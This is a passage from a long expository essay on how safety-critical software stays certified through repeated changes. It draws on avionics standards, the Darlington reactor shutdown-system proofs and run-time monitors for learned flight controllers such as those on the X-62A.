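The requirement to keep the old environment working matters because software can change even if nobody edits it, since a new compiler may translate the same source code into different machine instructions. Rushby notes that developers usually do not qualify their compilers, meaning that they do not show them to be trustworthy enough to replace other checks. This is one reason developers must test the executable code so thoroughly.

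The rules are more lenient about code that does not change. A developer who has moved to DO-178C processes may declare the whole program equivalent to DO-178C software, including parts that nobody has modified. An auditor therefore cannot assume from the declaration that every part was developed under the 2011 standard.

### Whether it matters who makes the change

The best argument for this approach is that it does not depend on any one programmer's memory or talent. The requirements, tests and traceability links stay with the program when people leave. The next programmer has to meet the same objectives as the first, and at the higher software levels someone else checks the work. Parnas worried that maintainers have to remember too much about what each piece of data means, and traceability is an attempt to write that knowledge down.

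The Patriot's clock conversion is a good test of this claim because programmers changed it in only some of the places that needed it. If the developers had linked every calculation of elapsed time to one requirement, an impact analysis would have listed those places. Testing that requirement after a long run would then have shown whether the two clock readings agreed. These steps don't need anyone who remembers writing the original code, but they do depend on accurate links. If a link were missing, the programmer and the checker would both miss the same place.

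The safety record of airliners also supports the process. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had blamed software error for any crash in passenger service. Software had also prevented many accidents. Systems that warn pilots of approaching ground had largely eliminated crashes in which a disoriented crew flew a sound aircraft into terrain, which once caused half of all aviation deaths. Later accidents, including two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, have made the record less reassuring.

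Rushby was not sure that the process alone explained the good record. Some of the faults behind the incidents he studied were so bad that he wondered how the software could have passed. He suggested that experienced companies with a strong safety culture, and aircraft makers who worked closely with their suppliers, might also have contributed. Engineers whom the FAA approves but the manufacturers employ do much of the oversight. They know their own systems well and review the work at set stages.

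Rushby saw these conditions weakening. Companies were outsourcing software work to suppliers without a tradition of safety culture, where the approved engineers were outside consultants who might lack unwritten knowledge of the system. If he is right, the process depends more than its defenders claim on who makes the change. The companies do not publish their internal data, so outsiders cannot easily separate the effect of the rules from that of the people who follow them.

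Replacing one kind of check with another raises a similar difficulty. Rushby finds three possible purposes behind MC/DC: making testing thorough, forcing developers to write very detailed requirements, and exposing code that no test can reach. The standard does not explain what MC/DC is for, so a later engineer who proposes a substitute, such as a formal proof, might achieve one of these purposes and unknowingly lose the other two.

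In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to write out the whole argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. They found it hard to discern the reasoning that connects the evidence to the conclusions. They also found that the argument depends on the safety assessment and the system requirements, which come from outside the software process. So if nobody reopens the safety assessment after a change, a developer can carry out every software step correctly and the aircraft can still be unsafe.

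### Correctness and failure rates

The main objection is Rushby's conundrum, that the target is a failure rate while the evidence is about correctness. From assurance level B to level A, the tolerable failure rate falls a hundredfold, from one failure in ten million hours to one in a billion. Rushby counted 65 objectives at level B and 66 at level A in the 1992 edition, and the extra one was MC/DC. Level A also required more independent checking, but nobody has shown that the two additions together make failures a hundred times rarer.

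Rushby's proposed solution starts from a stronger property than correctness. Software is perfect, in his sense, if it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Correct software does what its requirements specify, while perfect software does what they should have specified. Nobody can be sure that a program is perfect, but more evidence of correctness can reasonably make an assessor more confident that it is. The chance of a failure is then limited as follows:

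P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, which makes the first term of this product 1, and they typically ask for enough random testing to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, which makes the second term 1. The process would then have to reduce the chance of imperfection to about one in a billion, and Rushby does not believe that it does.

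Rushby suggests more modest numbers, starting from his rough estimate of one failure in ten million hours. Manufacturers also do a great deal of system testing on aircraft software for which they claim no credit, and this might plausibly show that imperfect software fails less than once in a thousand. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a chance of imperfection of about one in 10,000. He admits that the calculation is loose, partly because the formula is for failures per demand and the aviation figures are per hour.

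If every new version had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being imperfect, the chance that at least one of 50 versions was imperfect would be about 0.5%. With the 99.9% confidence per change discussed earlier, it would be about 5%. But Rushby inferred the one-in-10,000 figure from incidents, so it is not separate evidence that the process works. The figure also describes whole programs, and a hurried change by people new to the code may well carry more risk than the original development.

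The process is still useful without a failure rate. An impact analysis shows an assessor which parts of the old evidence a change has undermined, which a count of safe flights cannot do. A good analysis gives the assessor a reason to believe that the new version is no worse than the old one, though how strongly to believe it is a matter of judgement.

### When releases come faster than approvals

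A controlled process also takes time and money. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports a survey in which many developers regarded MC/DC as difficult and its cost as exorbitant. Airliner manufacturers can tolerate slow approval because they control when a new version goes out. Makers of firewalls, routers and operating systems have less choice, since attackers may exploit a flaw as soon as they learn of it.

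Many governments buy such products only with a certificate under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security. An accredited laboratory tests the product and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. According to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a review by a former evaluator at one of these laboratories, the process takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The certificate covers one version of the product in one configuration. If the vendor changes the software during an evaluation, weeks of recorded test evidence can become worthless.

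Once the vendor releases a security patch, the customer must either install it and leave the certified version or keep running software with a known flaw. A process called assurance continuity can extend a certificate to minor updates, but Patel finds that it takes longer than vendors take to release patches. If extending a certificate took six months and the vendor released a patch every month, the certified version would always be about six releases behind.

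Customers can also lose the certified state without installing anything. An administrator may switch on an old encryption option for one client, or forget to restore a setting after fixing a fault, and gets no warning that the certificate no longer applies. Patel's evidence is qualitative and comes partly from work at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, so it does not show how often any of this happens.

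Avionics developers avoid some of these problems because an airline normally cannot alter the approved configuration of its flight software. Delays would still build up if developers released new versions faster than they could analyse and test them. Some software vendors now release changes continuously, and Patel points out that such a product may have no stable version to certify.

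## The view that code can be proved again after each change: the Darlington reactor

When avionics developers change a program, they repeat the affected reviews and tests, and do much of this work by hand. Supporters of formal proof think it would be cheaper to redo only the part of a proof that a change affects and let a computer recheck the rest. They think the evidence for the new version would then be as strong as it was for the old one.

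Engineers first proved the shutdown software at the Darlington nuclear power station, east of Toronto, in 1989 and 1990, after the code was finished. The proof took so much labour that the regulator licensed the software on condition that nobody changed it. During the 1990s the engineers redesigned the software into a form they could change and prove again.

### Two shutdown systems and a dispute

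Each of Darlington's four reactors has two independent systems whose only job is to stop it. One drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. Each system has three identical computers that read the plant's sensors, and the reactor shuts down, or "trips", when two of the three signal a trip. According to *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011), these were the first nuclear safety systems in Canada to run on software. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum all worked on the later method or studied it closely.

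*An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) gives the most independent account of the first proof, based on interviews with both sides. In 1982 the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, had no objection in principle to computers. By 1987 its staff could not tell from the documents whether the software met its requirements. They hired David Parnas, who had left the missile defence panel because he thought nobody could trust the missile defence system's software.

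Parnas advised Ontario Hydro, the utility that ran Darlington, to rewrite the code. The utility and its supplier, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), refused. They had tested the code heavily without finding a safety problem, and they thought a rewrite would lose the confidence they had gained. In January 1989, with the first reactor nearly ready to start, Parnas proposed that they keep the code and prove that it did what it should.

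### The verification of 1989–90

Parnas, Asmis and Madey, in *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants*, describe the approach as a systematic comparison of a program's behaviour with its engineering specification. At Darlington this took four steps:

1. A team at AECL wrote down what each shutdown system had to do, as a set of mathematical tables. They worked from the existing documents and from expert knowledge of the reactors, without reference to the code.
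2. A team at Ontario Hydro worked through the code and wrote a table for every subprogram, giving its outputs in terms of its inputs.
3. Another team compared the two sets of tables. Where they differed, analysts worked out whether the difference would change how the system behaved.
4. The utility and AECL presented the results to the regulator in a walkthrough, with an independent consultant in the chair.

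An invented example shows what the teams were comparing. Suppose the reactor must trip when a pressure rises above 110 units. To keep the trip signal from flickering when the pressure hovers near 110, the engineers want the signal to stay on until the pressure falls below 108. The first team would write this table.

| Pressure | Trip signal |
|---|---|
| Above 110 | On |
| From 108 to 110 | Same as before |
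| Below 108 | Off |

The program might look quite different. It could calculate D = 110 − pressure, then switch the signal on if D is below 0 and off if D is above 2. The second team would work out that D is below 0 when the pressure is above 110, and above 2 when the pressure is below 108. They would then write a table in terms of pressure alone, which would match the first one.

If the programmer had written "0 or below" by mistake, the table from the code would show the signal switching on at exactly 110. A tester would notice the mistake only by trying that value, but anyone comparing the tables would see it. The engineers might then leave the code alone, because tripping slightly early is safe. Parnas told Craigen and colleagues that the engineers changed the code only where a difference raised a safety concern.

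The tables also had to obey two rules, set out in Wassyng and Lawford's *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods* (2003). Every possible input must fall in some row, and no input may fall in two. When engineers later change a table, a simple check of these rules can find an incomplete change before anyone runs the program. For example, if an engineer widens the band by changing the last row to "below 106" but forgets the middle row, the check finds that a pressure of 107 falls in no row.

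### What the proof cost

The teams did almost all of this work manually and laid out the tables in spreadsheets. Up to 30 people worked on the comparison at one time. Wassyng was hired for six weeks and stayed nearly ten months. The specifications, code and proofs filled 25 three-inch binders for each shutdown system.

The programs were small. Craigen and colleagues initially reported 7,000 lines of FORTRAN for the first system, 13,000 lines of Pascal for the second and 6,000 lines of assembler across both. They then asked for an exact count of the first system, which came to 22,133 lines. Only 2,547 of these were executable, and the rest were comments.

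Ontario Hydro had expected software to save it C$1 million. Craigen and colleagues estimate that the verification took 35 person-years. They put the cost of the shutdown computers, including hardware, at about C$16 million and the cost of the verification at a quarter of that, or C$4 million. The verification also held up the licence by at least two or three months while Ontario Hydro was paying C$20 million a month in interest, at a cost of C$40–60 million.

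Kelly gives a higher figure in *Parnas Tables*. He worked on the verification for a year, at 60 to 70 hours a week, and later retired from the utility's successor, Ontario Power Generation. His slides give the cost as about $18 million for the proof and over $30 million for the whole exercise, "with no increase in safety". The $18 million is roughly the product of four numbers, apparently 60 people, 60 hours a week, 52 weeks and $100 an hour. Craigen and colleagues report about half as many people, so their figure is probably closer for the verification itself.

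Kelly's verdict on safety also seems too harsh. Parnas said that the review found a major error, caused by an ambiguous document, which earlier tests and reviews had missed. Craigen and colleagues concluded that the teams changed the code in a few places where safety was at stake. That is still a small benefit for 35 person-years of work. Kelly has a stronger case in objecting that the proof left out the compiler, the timing and the small operating kernel beneath the programs. Asmis, who ran the division that reviewed the software, writes in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software* that the regulator accepted the gap for tools such as the compiler because they had a good record in service and testing would check them.

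### A licence that allowed no changes

In February 1990 the regulator licensed Darlington for full power. It told Ontario Hydro that the software was "acceptable for the present" but "unsuitable in the longer term", and that the utility would have to redesign it. Until it did, according to Wassyng and colleagues, the licence allowed no changes to the shutdown systems. The regulator thought it could not judge the safety of a change without repeating the whole verification as well as the tests.

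At 35 person-years each time, one change a year would have kept 35 people busy permanently. Before the freeze, programmers had changed the code much more often. Kelly shows the log of a subroutine that averaged readings from neutron detectors. The log has 12 dated entries between August 1988 and July 1989, and the names of five people. The subroutine had only 34 executable lines, but its tables ran to about 21 pages.

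The work was so hard to repeat partly because the teams had gone from code to requirements in a single step. Parnas and the regulator also blamed the structure of the code. Ontario Hydro and AECL disagreed, and so did Nancy Leveson, whom the utility had hired to review the software. She had been happy with the way it imitated an older hardware shutdown system.

### Hiding what is likely to change

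Ontario Hydro and AECL began by writing rules for the new software, and first issued them for trial in December 1990. The second revision is CANDU Computer Systems Engineering Centre of Excellence's *Standard for Software Engineering of Safety Critical Software* (1999). CANDU is the Canadian reactor design that Darlington uses. The standard covers revising software as well as creating it, and requires engineers to verify software mathematically and to follow their procedures until they retire the system. Asmis says that the regulator wanted engineers to be able to change or replace software through a managed process, as they do with other components.

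The new design used information hiding, a rule Parnas had proposed about twenty years earlier. Programmers list the decisions they expect to change and put each one in its own module. The rest of the program uses the module only through a fixed interface, so it does not depend on how the module works inside. If the Patriot's programmers had kept the clock conversion in one module, they would have had to replace it only once.

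The engineers at Darlington started listing likely changes while they were still writing the requirements, and the programmers added to the list during design. They also listed unlikely changes. It took them about two years to make information hiding work the first time.

Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, give the example of a coolant temperature of 500.3 kelvin. The sensor turns it into 3.4 volts, a converter turns the voltage into a count of 2,785, and a module turns the count back into 500 kelvin. If engineers fit a different sensor, they change this module and its proof, and the rest of the program still receives a temperature in kelvin.

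Engineers split the new verification into two smaller steps, proving first that the design met the requirements and then that the code met the design. They also divided the first step into blocks and proved that each block gives correct outputs if its inputs are correct.

This division keeps the effect of a change local. For example, block 1 might calculate an average pressure that block 2 uses to decide whether to trip. The proof of block 2 holds for any correct average, however block 1 obtains it. If the engineers decide to ignore the highest of four readings, they rewrite the requirement and design for block 1 and prove that block again. The proof of block 2 still holds unless the new average can take values that the proof did not cover.

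### Proving a setpoint for a range

Engineers often want to change numbers without changing the logic. The redesign allowed for this by defining constants as ranges, and the proofs covered every value in each range.

In the pressure example, let the setpoint be k, where k can be anything from 100 to 120. The trip signal comes on when the pressure is above k and goes off when it falls below k − 2. Suppose also that the sensor cannot report more than 125, so it reads 125 at every higher pressure. The proof has two cases:

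- At pressures up to 125 the reading equals the pressure, so the program makes the same comparisons as the table and gives the same answer.
- At pressures above 125 the table requires a trip. The reading stays at 125, which is above k because k is at most 120, so the program trips.

This argument doesn't depend on k being 110, so the engineers can move the setpoint to 115 without a new proof. They still have to show that 115 is a safe trip pressure, since the proof shows only that the program will trip at the number it is given. A setpoint outside the range needs new work.

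| New setpoint | Inside the proved range? | New proof needed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | Yes | No | The existing proof covers it |
| 124 | No | Yes | The proof succeeds, because 125 is above 124 |
| 125 | No | Yes | The proof fails, because 125 is not above 125 |

With the setpoint at 125, the sensor's reading could never go above it, so the signal would stay off however high the pressure rose. A tester who fed the program a reading of 130 would see it trip correctly, because the test would bypass the sensor. Trying to prove the program again would expose the fault, because the requirement concerns the real pressure.

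### Running the proofs again

The redesigned software for the first shutdown system handled 84 inputs and 27 outputs. It had about 60 modules and 40,000 lines, including comments, which made it nearly twice as long as the old version. The published counts do not show how much of the added length was executable code.

Lawford and Wassyng report that the theorem prover PVS proved roughly 70% of the more than 200 blocks in the redesign. Custom tools took the tables from the engineers' everyday word-processor files. If the requirements, the design or the verification documents changed, the tools could rerun all these proofs overnight and list the ones that failed. The engineers could see from the list which changes mattered, much as they would from failed regression tests.

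The tables were also the project's only specification. Lawford and Wassyng have seen experts write a separate formal version of a system's documents, publish a paper and leave. Nobody on the project then understands the formal version or keeps it up to date. At Darlington the design and the proof used the same file, so a programmer could not change the design without also changing the version used in the proof.

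Proving the software again still took more than a night. The other 30% of the blocks, at least 60 of them, involved matters such as timing, and engineers argued those by hand. They also repeated by hand everything that PVS had proved. Nobody had qualified the prover to the standard required for the shutdown system, so the regulator would give little credit for a result that depended on it alone. Lawford and Wassyng suggest using two different tools instead. Engineers would then do by hand only the proofs that neither tool could complete.

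### Auditing a slice

The regulator first agreed to the development process for the redesigned software. When the work was finished, instead of checking every proof, it chose one part of the system, a "slice", and had the engineers walk through it. Wassyng and colleagues recommend this model because developers who cannot predict the slice have to do all of the work properly.

A random audit is more likely to find a mistake when mistakes are common. If a system has 200 blocks and the regulator picks 20 at random, the chance of picking at least one block with a faulty proof is about 66% when ten blocks have faulty proofs, and 10% when only one does. An audit is therefore likely to expose a careless team but will probably miss a single mistake by a careful one. A small change is more likely to introduce a single mistake, but the regulator could then examine every block that the engineers changed.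 Lawford and Wassyng add that where proofs are automated, an auditor can rerun them all.

### Limits of the Darlington case

The redesigned program was about a twenty-fifth of the size of the Patriot's. Engineers elsewhere have since produced machine-checked proofs of larger systems, but we cannot tell from Darlington how the effort of proof grows with size. A shutdown system also has an unusually simple job. Separate computers handle the plant's ordinary control, and the physics that determines when a reactor must stop does not change from year to year. Likely changes are therefore much easier to list than they are for a missile defence system, because an enemy can choose new weapons.

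The engineers also had one regulator, which followed their work for years and helped settle the rules. Wassyng and colleagues admit that this was possible only because the regulator dealt with few companies, and that most regulators do not have the time.

Wassyng and Lawford say that information hiding makes only expected changes easy. Suppose the pressure setpoint unexpectedly had to vary with the reactor's power. The pressure module would need a new input, other modules would have to supply it, and the engineers would have to redo the proofs of all the blocks involved. They could still do this, but the amount of work would depend on how far the change spread.

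Some requirements were also ambiguous despite the precision of the tables. They gave no timing tolerance for some internal calculations. One team took this to mean that any delay was acceptable and another that none was, and both cited the precision of the mathematics in support. The tables also could not show why a requirement existed if people had forgotten the reason. In at least one case, the engineers kept an old requirement whose purpose nobody had recorded, and it later caused problems.

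Nearly everything published about the redesign comes from people who took part in it. Wassyng advised the utility from 1989 to 2002, so for thirteen years the engineers could ask someone who had worked on the first proof. Programmers who arrive later will have the tables and written procedures, which give the reason for each step. They may also have to keep the old tools working, because those tools depend on particular versions of a word processor. Wassyng and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the method had stood the test of time, but they do not list any changes made to the redesigned software in service or say what any change cost. The reports of overnight proofs come from the redesign project, when the original team was still there.

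## The view that change should be confined: partitions, monitors and backup controllers

Avionics developers and the engineers at Darlington both had to examine every change they made. Some engineers prefer to design a system so that most changes cannot do serious harm. They concentrate on the few parts that keep the rest of the system within limits, and an authority certifies those parts. Programmers may then change everything else as often as they like, provided the certified parts stay the same and still enforce those limits.

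Partitions confine the effects of a software change by protecting programs from one another, while runtime monitors do so by protecting the whole system from its controller.

### Separate programs on a shared computer

Older airliners gave each function its own computer. Rushby explains that a faulty autopilot on those aircraft might send bad data to the flight management system, but could not stop that system from calculating. Newer aircraft run many functions on shared computers, so the operating system has to keep them separate.

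Many avionics operating systems follow ARINC 653, an industry standard that separates applications in memory and in time. The processor stops each application from writing outside its own area of memory. The operating system repeats a fixed schedule many times a second, perhaps every 100 milliseconds, and each application runs only in its own window of that schedule.

| Application | Window (milliseconds) |
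|---|---|
| Autopilot | 0–30 |
| Cockpit displays | 30–70 |
| Maintenance log | 70–80 |
| Unused | 80–100 |

Suppose a new version of the maintenance log contains a loop that never ends. The operating system stops it at 80 milliseconds, and the autopilot starts on time in the next cycle. The airline loses some maintenance data, but the aircraft flies normally.

Partitions save a great deal of work because they stop a fault in the log from disabling the autopilot. The log's developers can then work to its own assurance level instead of the autopilot's, and can replace it later without retesting the autopilot's logic. The partitioning software itself needs evidence for the highest assurance level of any application on the computer, and it has to keep working when the hardware develops a fault.

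After replacing an application, developers must still check that the new version finishes its work within its time window and memory. If it needs 15 milliseconds instead of 10, somebody has to edit the schedule, which every application depends on. Rushby notes that the configuration of one shared platform may run to hundreds of thousands of lines. Developers must also check that the new version sends the same data in the same form, because a partition will not stop it from reporting altitude in metres to a display that expects feet.

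DO-297, the industry guidance for these shared computers, allows an authority to accept the platform, each application and the assembled system in separate steps, called incremental acceptance. Rushby finds that, besides robust partitioning, DO-297 essentially requires developers to show that each function works both alone and with the other software on a fully loaded platform. They therefore have to test the loaded platform again after replacing one application, even if they can keep the other applications' own test results.

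The FAA also lets developers carry evidence for reusable software, such as an operating system, from one aircraft to another, but it still certifies only the whole aircraft. Rushby cites an incident that supports this caution, in which false signals that the thrust reversers had unlatched made the slats on the wings' leading edges retract during take-off. A partition does not prevent this, because the harmful message travels along a permitted route.

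Rushby wants frameworks to guarantee more than separation. One such guarantee is monotonicity, which means that replacing a component with a better one never makes the system worse. The Patriot's software lacked this property because a better clock conversion made its tracking worse.

### A monitor that does not depend on the controller

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described an arrangement called Simplex, which lets people use a complicated controller without having to trust it. A backup controller and the decision logic that switches to it are both simple and thoroughly checked. The logic switches to the backup if the complicated controller is about to put the system in a state from which the backup could not recover it. ASTM F3269, an industry standard first published in 2017 for drones, applies the same idea to aircraft under the name run-time assurance.

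For example, suppose a governor outside the controller limits a delivery vehicle on a private road to 20 m/s, and the vehicle's brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second. It then needs at most v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop.

The monitor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle every 0.1 seconds. If an obstacle is just beyond the takeover distance at one check, the vehicle could travel another 2 metres before the next. The monitor must therefore take over at 42 metres plus the most the sensor can overstate the distance, which makes 43 metres for a sensor error of up to 1 metre.

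This calculation does not involve the controller, so the vehicle would still stop in time whether the controller was a short program, a neural network or a program with a serious bug. The developers can replace the controller any number of times without redoing the calculation. It covers every possible controller, much as one proof at Darlington covered a whole range of setpoints.

It does not cover every vehicle or road. If the brakes slow the vehicle at only 2.5 m/s² on a wet surface, it needs 80 metres to stop. A monitor that took over at 42 metres would let it hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s. The calculation also assumes a stationary obstacle.

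A single takeover distance is also too cautious at low speed. At 5 m/s the vehicle can stop in 2.5 metres, but this monitor would halt it 42 metres from a loading bay. A monitor that reads the speed can let the vehicle go closer, but it must allow for the controller speeding up before the next check. If the motor can add 3 m/s every second, the takeover distance at 5 m/s is about 3.3 metres plus sensor error. Fitting a stronger motor would invalidate this calculation.

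Rushby also explains how much a monitor adds to safety. Two separately written controllers may fail together, as Knight and Leveson's programs did, so an assessor cannot simply multiply their failure rates. With a monitor, the assessor can multiply the controller's failure rate by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, because a perfect monitor does not fail on any input, however difficult.

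Suppose that probability is one in 10,000. To meet civil aviation's target of one in a billion per hour, the controller may create a danger no more than about once in 100,000 hours. A new version that needed rescuing every 100 hours would achieve only about one in a million per hour. Developers therefore cannot install any controller they like, but they can measure how often a new one needs rescuing, because a rescue does no harm when the monitor works. About 300,000 hours without a rescue, or six days' flying for a fleet of 6,000 aircraft, would support the claim that the controller meets the limit, at 95% confidence.

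### The X-62A

The main flight test of this idea with learned control policies used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight controls. Learned policies flew the aircraft in mock dogfights as part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

The aircraft's monitor, a system of "safety trips", was much older than the policies. Engineers proved it in the late 1990s, according to The Air Current, an aviation trade publication. It checks more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. In 2022 engineers upgraded the computers to run machine-learning models but left the safety trips alone. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the policies "completely unproven robots" but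 classed every test flight as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal flying in an F-16.

This allowed quick changes. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, describes 12 flights in December 2022 flown by policies from ACE and from one of its own programmes. Engineers switched from one programme's software to the other's in minutes. They could update a policy with data from one flight and fly it again within hours, which an official credited to the design of the safety trips. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers updated the flight control laws overnight and flew the new version the next morning.

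The Air Force's announcement, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), confirms that the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, an average of about 4,800 lines per flight. The figure counts written code, but retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour without changing a line. Kohler does not separate changes to the policies from changes to the software around them.

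In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. The safety pilots never had to use their switch to disconnect the AI in the dogfights, but they would have had very little time to do so.

Some of the safety also came from the policies themselves. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes a Defense Department update saying that, "in advance of formal verification methods", the team trained and tested the policies to avoid collisions and obey combat training rules. Where the team relied on a policy to follow a rule, it had to check after each retraining that the policy still did so, because a reviewer cannot tell this from the altered weights.

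The X-62A flights are good evidence that a fixed monitor makes rapid change safe enough for flight testing, but much weaker evidence about certification. Taken alone, 21 flights without an accident show only that the chance of an accident was below about 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. Most of the confidence in the flights' safety came from the long record of the safety trips and from the pilots on board. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the school, told reporters that there was no pathway to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024).

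### Combat aircraft without a safety pilot

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists conditions the X-62A had not yet faced, including real sensors, enemy interference and uncooperative opponents. The Test Pilot School tested real sensors in April 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes eight flights, with a safety pilot still on board, in which an AI agent used live infrared data to intercept a T-38 jet 27 times.

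The Air Force is also buying jets that have no room for a pilot. These Collaborative Combat Aircraft will fly with piloted fighters, and the Air Force wants 500 of them ready for combat by 2032. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed that October.

*U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Air Force awarded separate contracts for producing its Collaborative Combat Aircraft and for their mission autonomy software. Buying the two separately is one way to confine change. In principle, the Air Force can replace the software that chooses tactics without changing the software that keeps the aircraft flying, as long as the boundary between them holds.

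That October, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad orders in flight, and the drone's onboard software worked out how to carry them out. According to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or give details of the software, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the software came from machine learning or what kept it within limits.

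The Air Force keeps the decision to fire outside the software. *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (Primary Ignition, 2026), an article for investors, reports that a YFQ-44A fired a live missile at a digital target in July 2026 after a human operator authorised the shot. The YFQ-42 launched the same type of missile from its internal bay in a test reported in December (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*). Requiring a human to approve each shot works like a monitor with one rule, which stays the same however often programmers change the software.

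A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, injuring no one. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that General Atomics traced the crash to the way the autopilot calculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and that the type flew again after software changes. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* adds that the autopilot was a new design for the prototype. An automatic backup that relied on the same calculation would have failed along with the main controller, so a monitor that switched to it would not have prevented the crash.

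### Where confinement fails

A monitor can only react to what it measures. At Warsaw, a monitor that read the same wheel sensors as the A320's interlock would also have classed the aircraft as airborne. Some hazards do not correspond to any limit a monitor could check. A combat aircraft may be at a safe height and speed when it fires at a friendly aircraft.

Monitors also depend on assumptions about other people's behaviour. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines the hazards of a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly as wingman to another aircraft. The monitor had to keep the flight safe only for "reasonable" speeds, turns and altitudes of the lead aircraft. Outside the foreseen conditions, the pilots of both aircraft were to take over and end the test.

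The backup controller also needs a safe state to put the system in. A delivery vehicle can stop and a reactor can shut down. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical robot that inspects a nuclear store, and halts and waits for rescue if the radiation gets too high. An aircraft cannot halt, so its backup might be a level turn away from danger, which does not help in a narrow valley or with an enemy behind it.

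For some systems, failing to act is disastrous. Rushby says that a monitor turns a malfunction into a loss of function, because other systems ignore a controller whose monitor has raised an alarm. That is an improvement for an autopilot if the pilot can fly by hand. It would not have helped the soldiers at Dhahran, because the Patriot failed by not engaging the missile.

A monitor can also take over too often. If it checks a limit ten times a second, and a noisy sensor causes a false alarm once in a million checks, there will be one false alarm about every 28 hours. With 200 such limits, as many as the X-62A has, there would be one about every eight minutes. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring three bad readings in a row before the monitor acts, but the delivery vehicle would then travel up to 6 metres before the takeover instead of 2, so the monitor would have to intervene earlier,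 at 46 metres.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tried to make takeovers less abrupt. Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began now, and finds the smallest margin h to any limit along the way. It then mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

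Here β is a positive number that sets how early the backup starts to act. With a large margin, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally. When the margin reaches zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

Suppose the delivery vehicle's controller commands an acceleration of 3 m/s², the backup would brake at 5 m/s², and β is 0.1 per metre. With a margin of 10 metres, λ is 0.37, so the two commands nearly cancel and the vehicle holds its speed. With a margin of 2 metres, λ is 0.82 and the vehicle brakes at about 3.5 m/s².

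Guardrails were tested in flight on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot instead of a learned policy. The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 test scenarios, but the measured g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. Their mathematical model assumes that g-force responds to commands without overshooting, so holding the command within the limits should have been enough. They attribute the excess to the delay between a command and the aircraft's response.

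A fraction of a g did no harm in these tests, but the guarantee was proved for a simplified aircraft, a point mass in still air. For it to hold for the real aircraft, engineers have to add a margin, as they did for the sensor error in the delivery vehicle.

People change monitors too. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a monitor for a neural-network controller, designed using a simple aircraft model. When the researchers moved it to a more realistic simulation of the X-62A, they adjusted its settings to prevent limit violations. The scheme proposed by Abeywickrama and colleagues also includes resetting a monitor's thresholds after the system changes. Each adjustment creates a new version of the part that was supposed to stay the same. A monitor is usually small enough for engineers to test thoroughly or prove again,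 but someone has to notice that the change requires this.

This is easy to miss when the change looks like an ordinary setting. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the April 2026 tests included improved rules to keep the aircraft within operating limits set by users. A limit that users can set may be part of the calculation behind another limit. If an operator raised the delivery vehicle's speed cap from 20 to 25 m/s, the monitor would have to take over at 65 metres instead of 42, even though nobody had changed the controller or the monitor.

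## Whether many changes by many people make code worse

Each way of keeping software certified depends on an assumption about how repeated changes affect a program. An assessor who carries an old record over to a new version assumes that a change rarely makes the program worse. Engineers who do an impact analysis assume they can still work out what a change will affect, and a proof takes little work to redo only while the program keeps its designers' structure. Engineers who confine changes to certain parts of a program worry less, because they expect those parts to go wrong occasionally. Researchers have studied the effects of change since the 1970s, mostly in commercial programs whose owners recorded every edit.

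### Lehman's laws and software ageing

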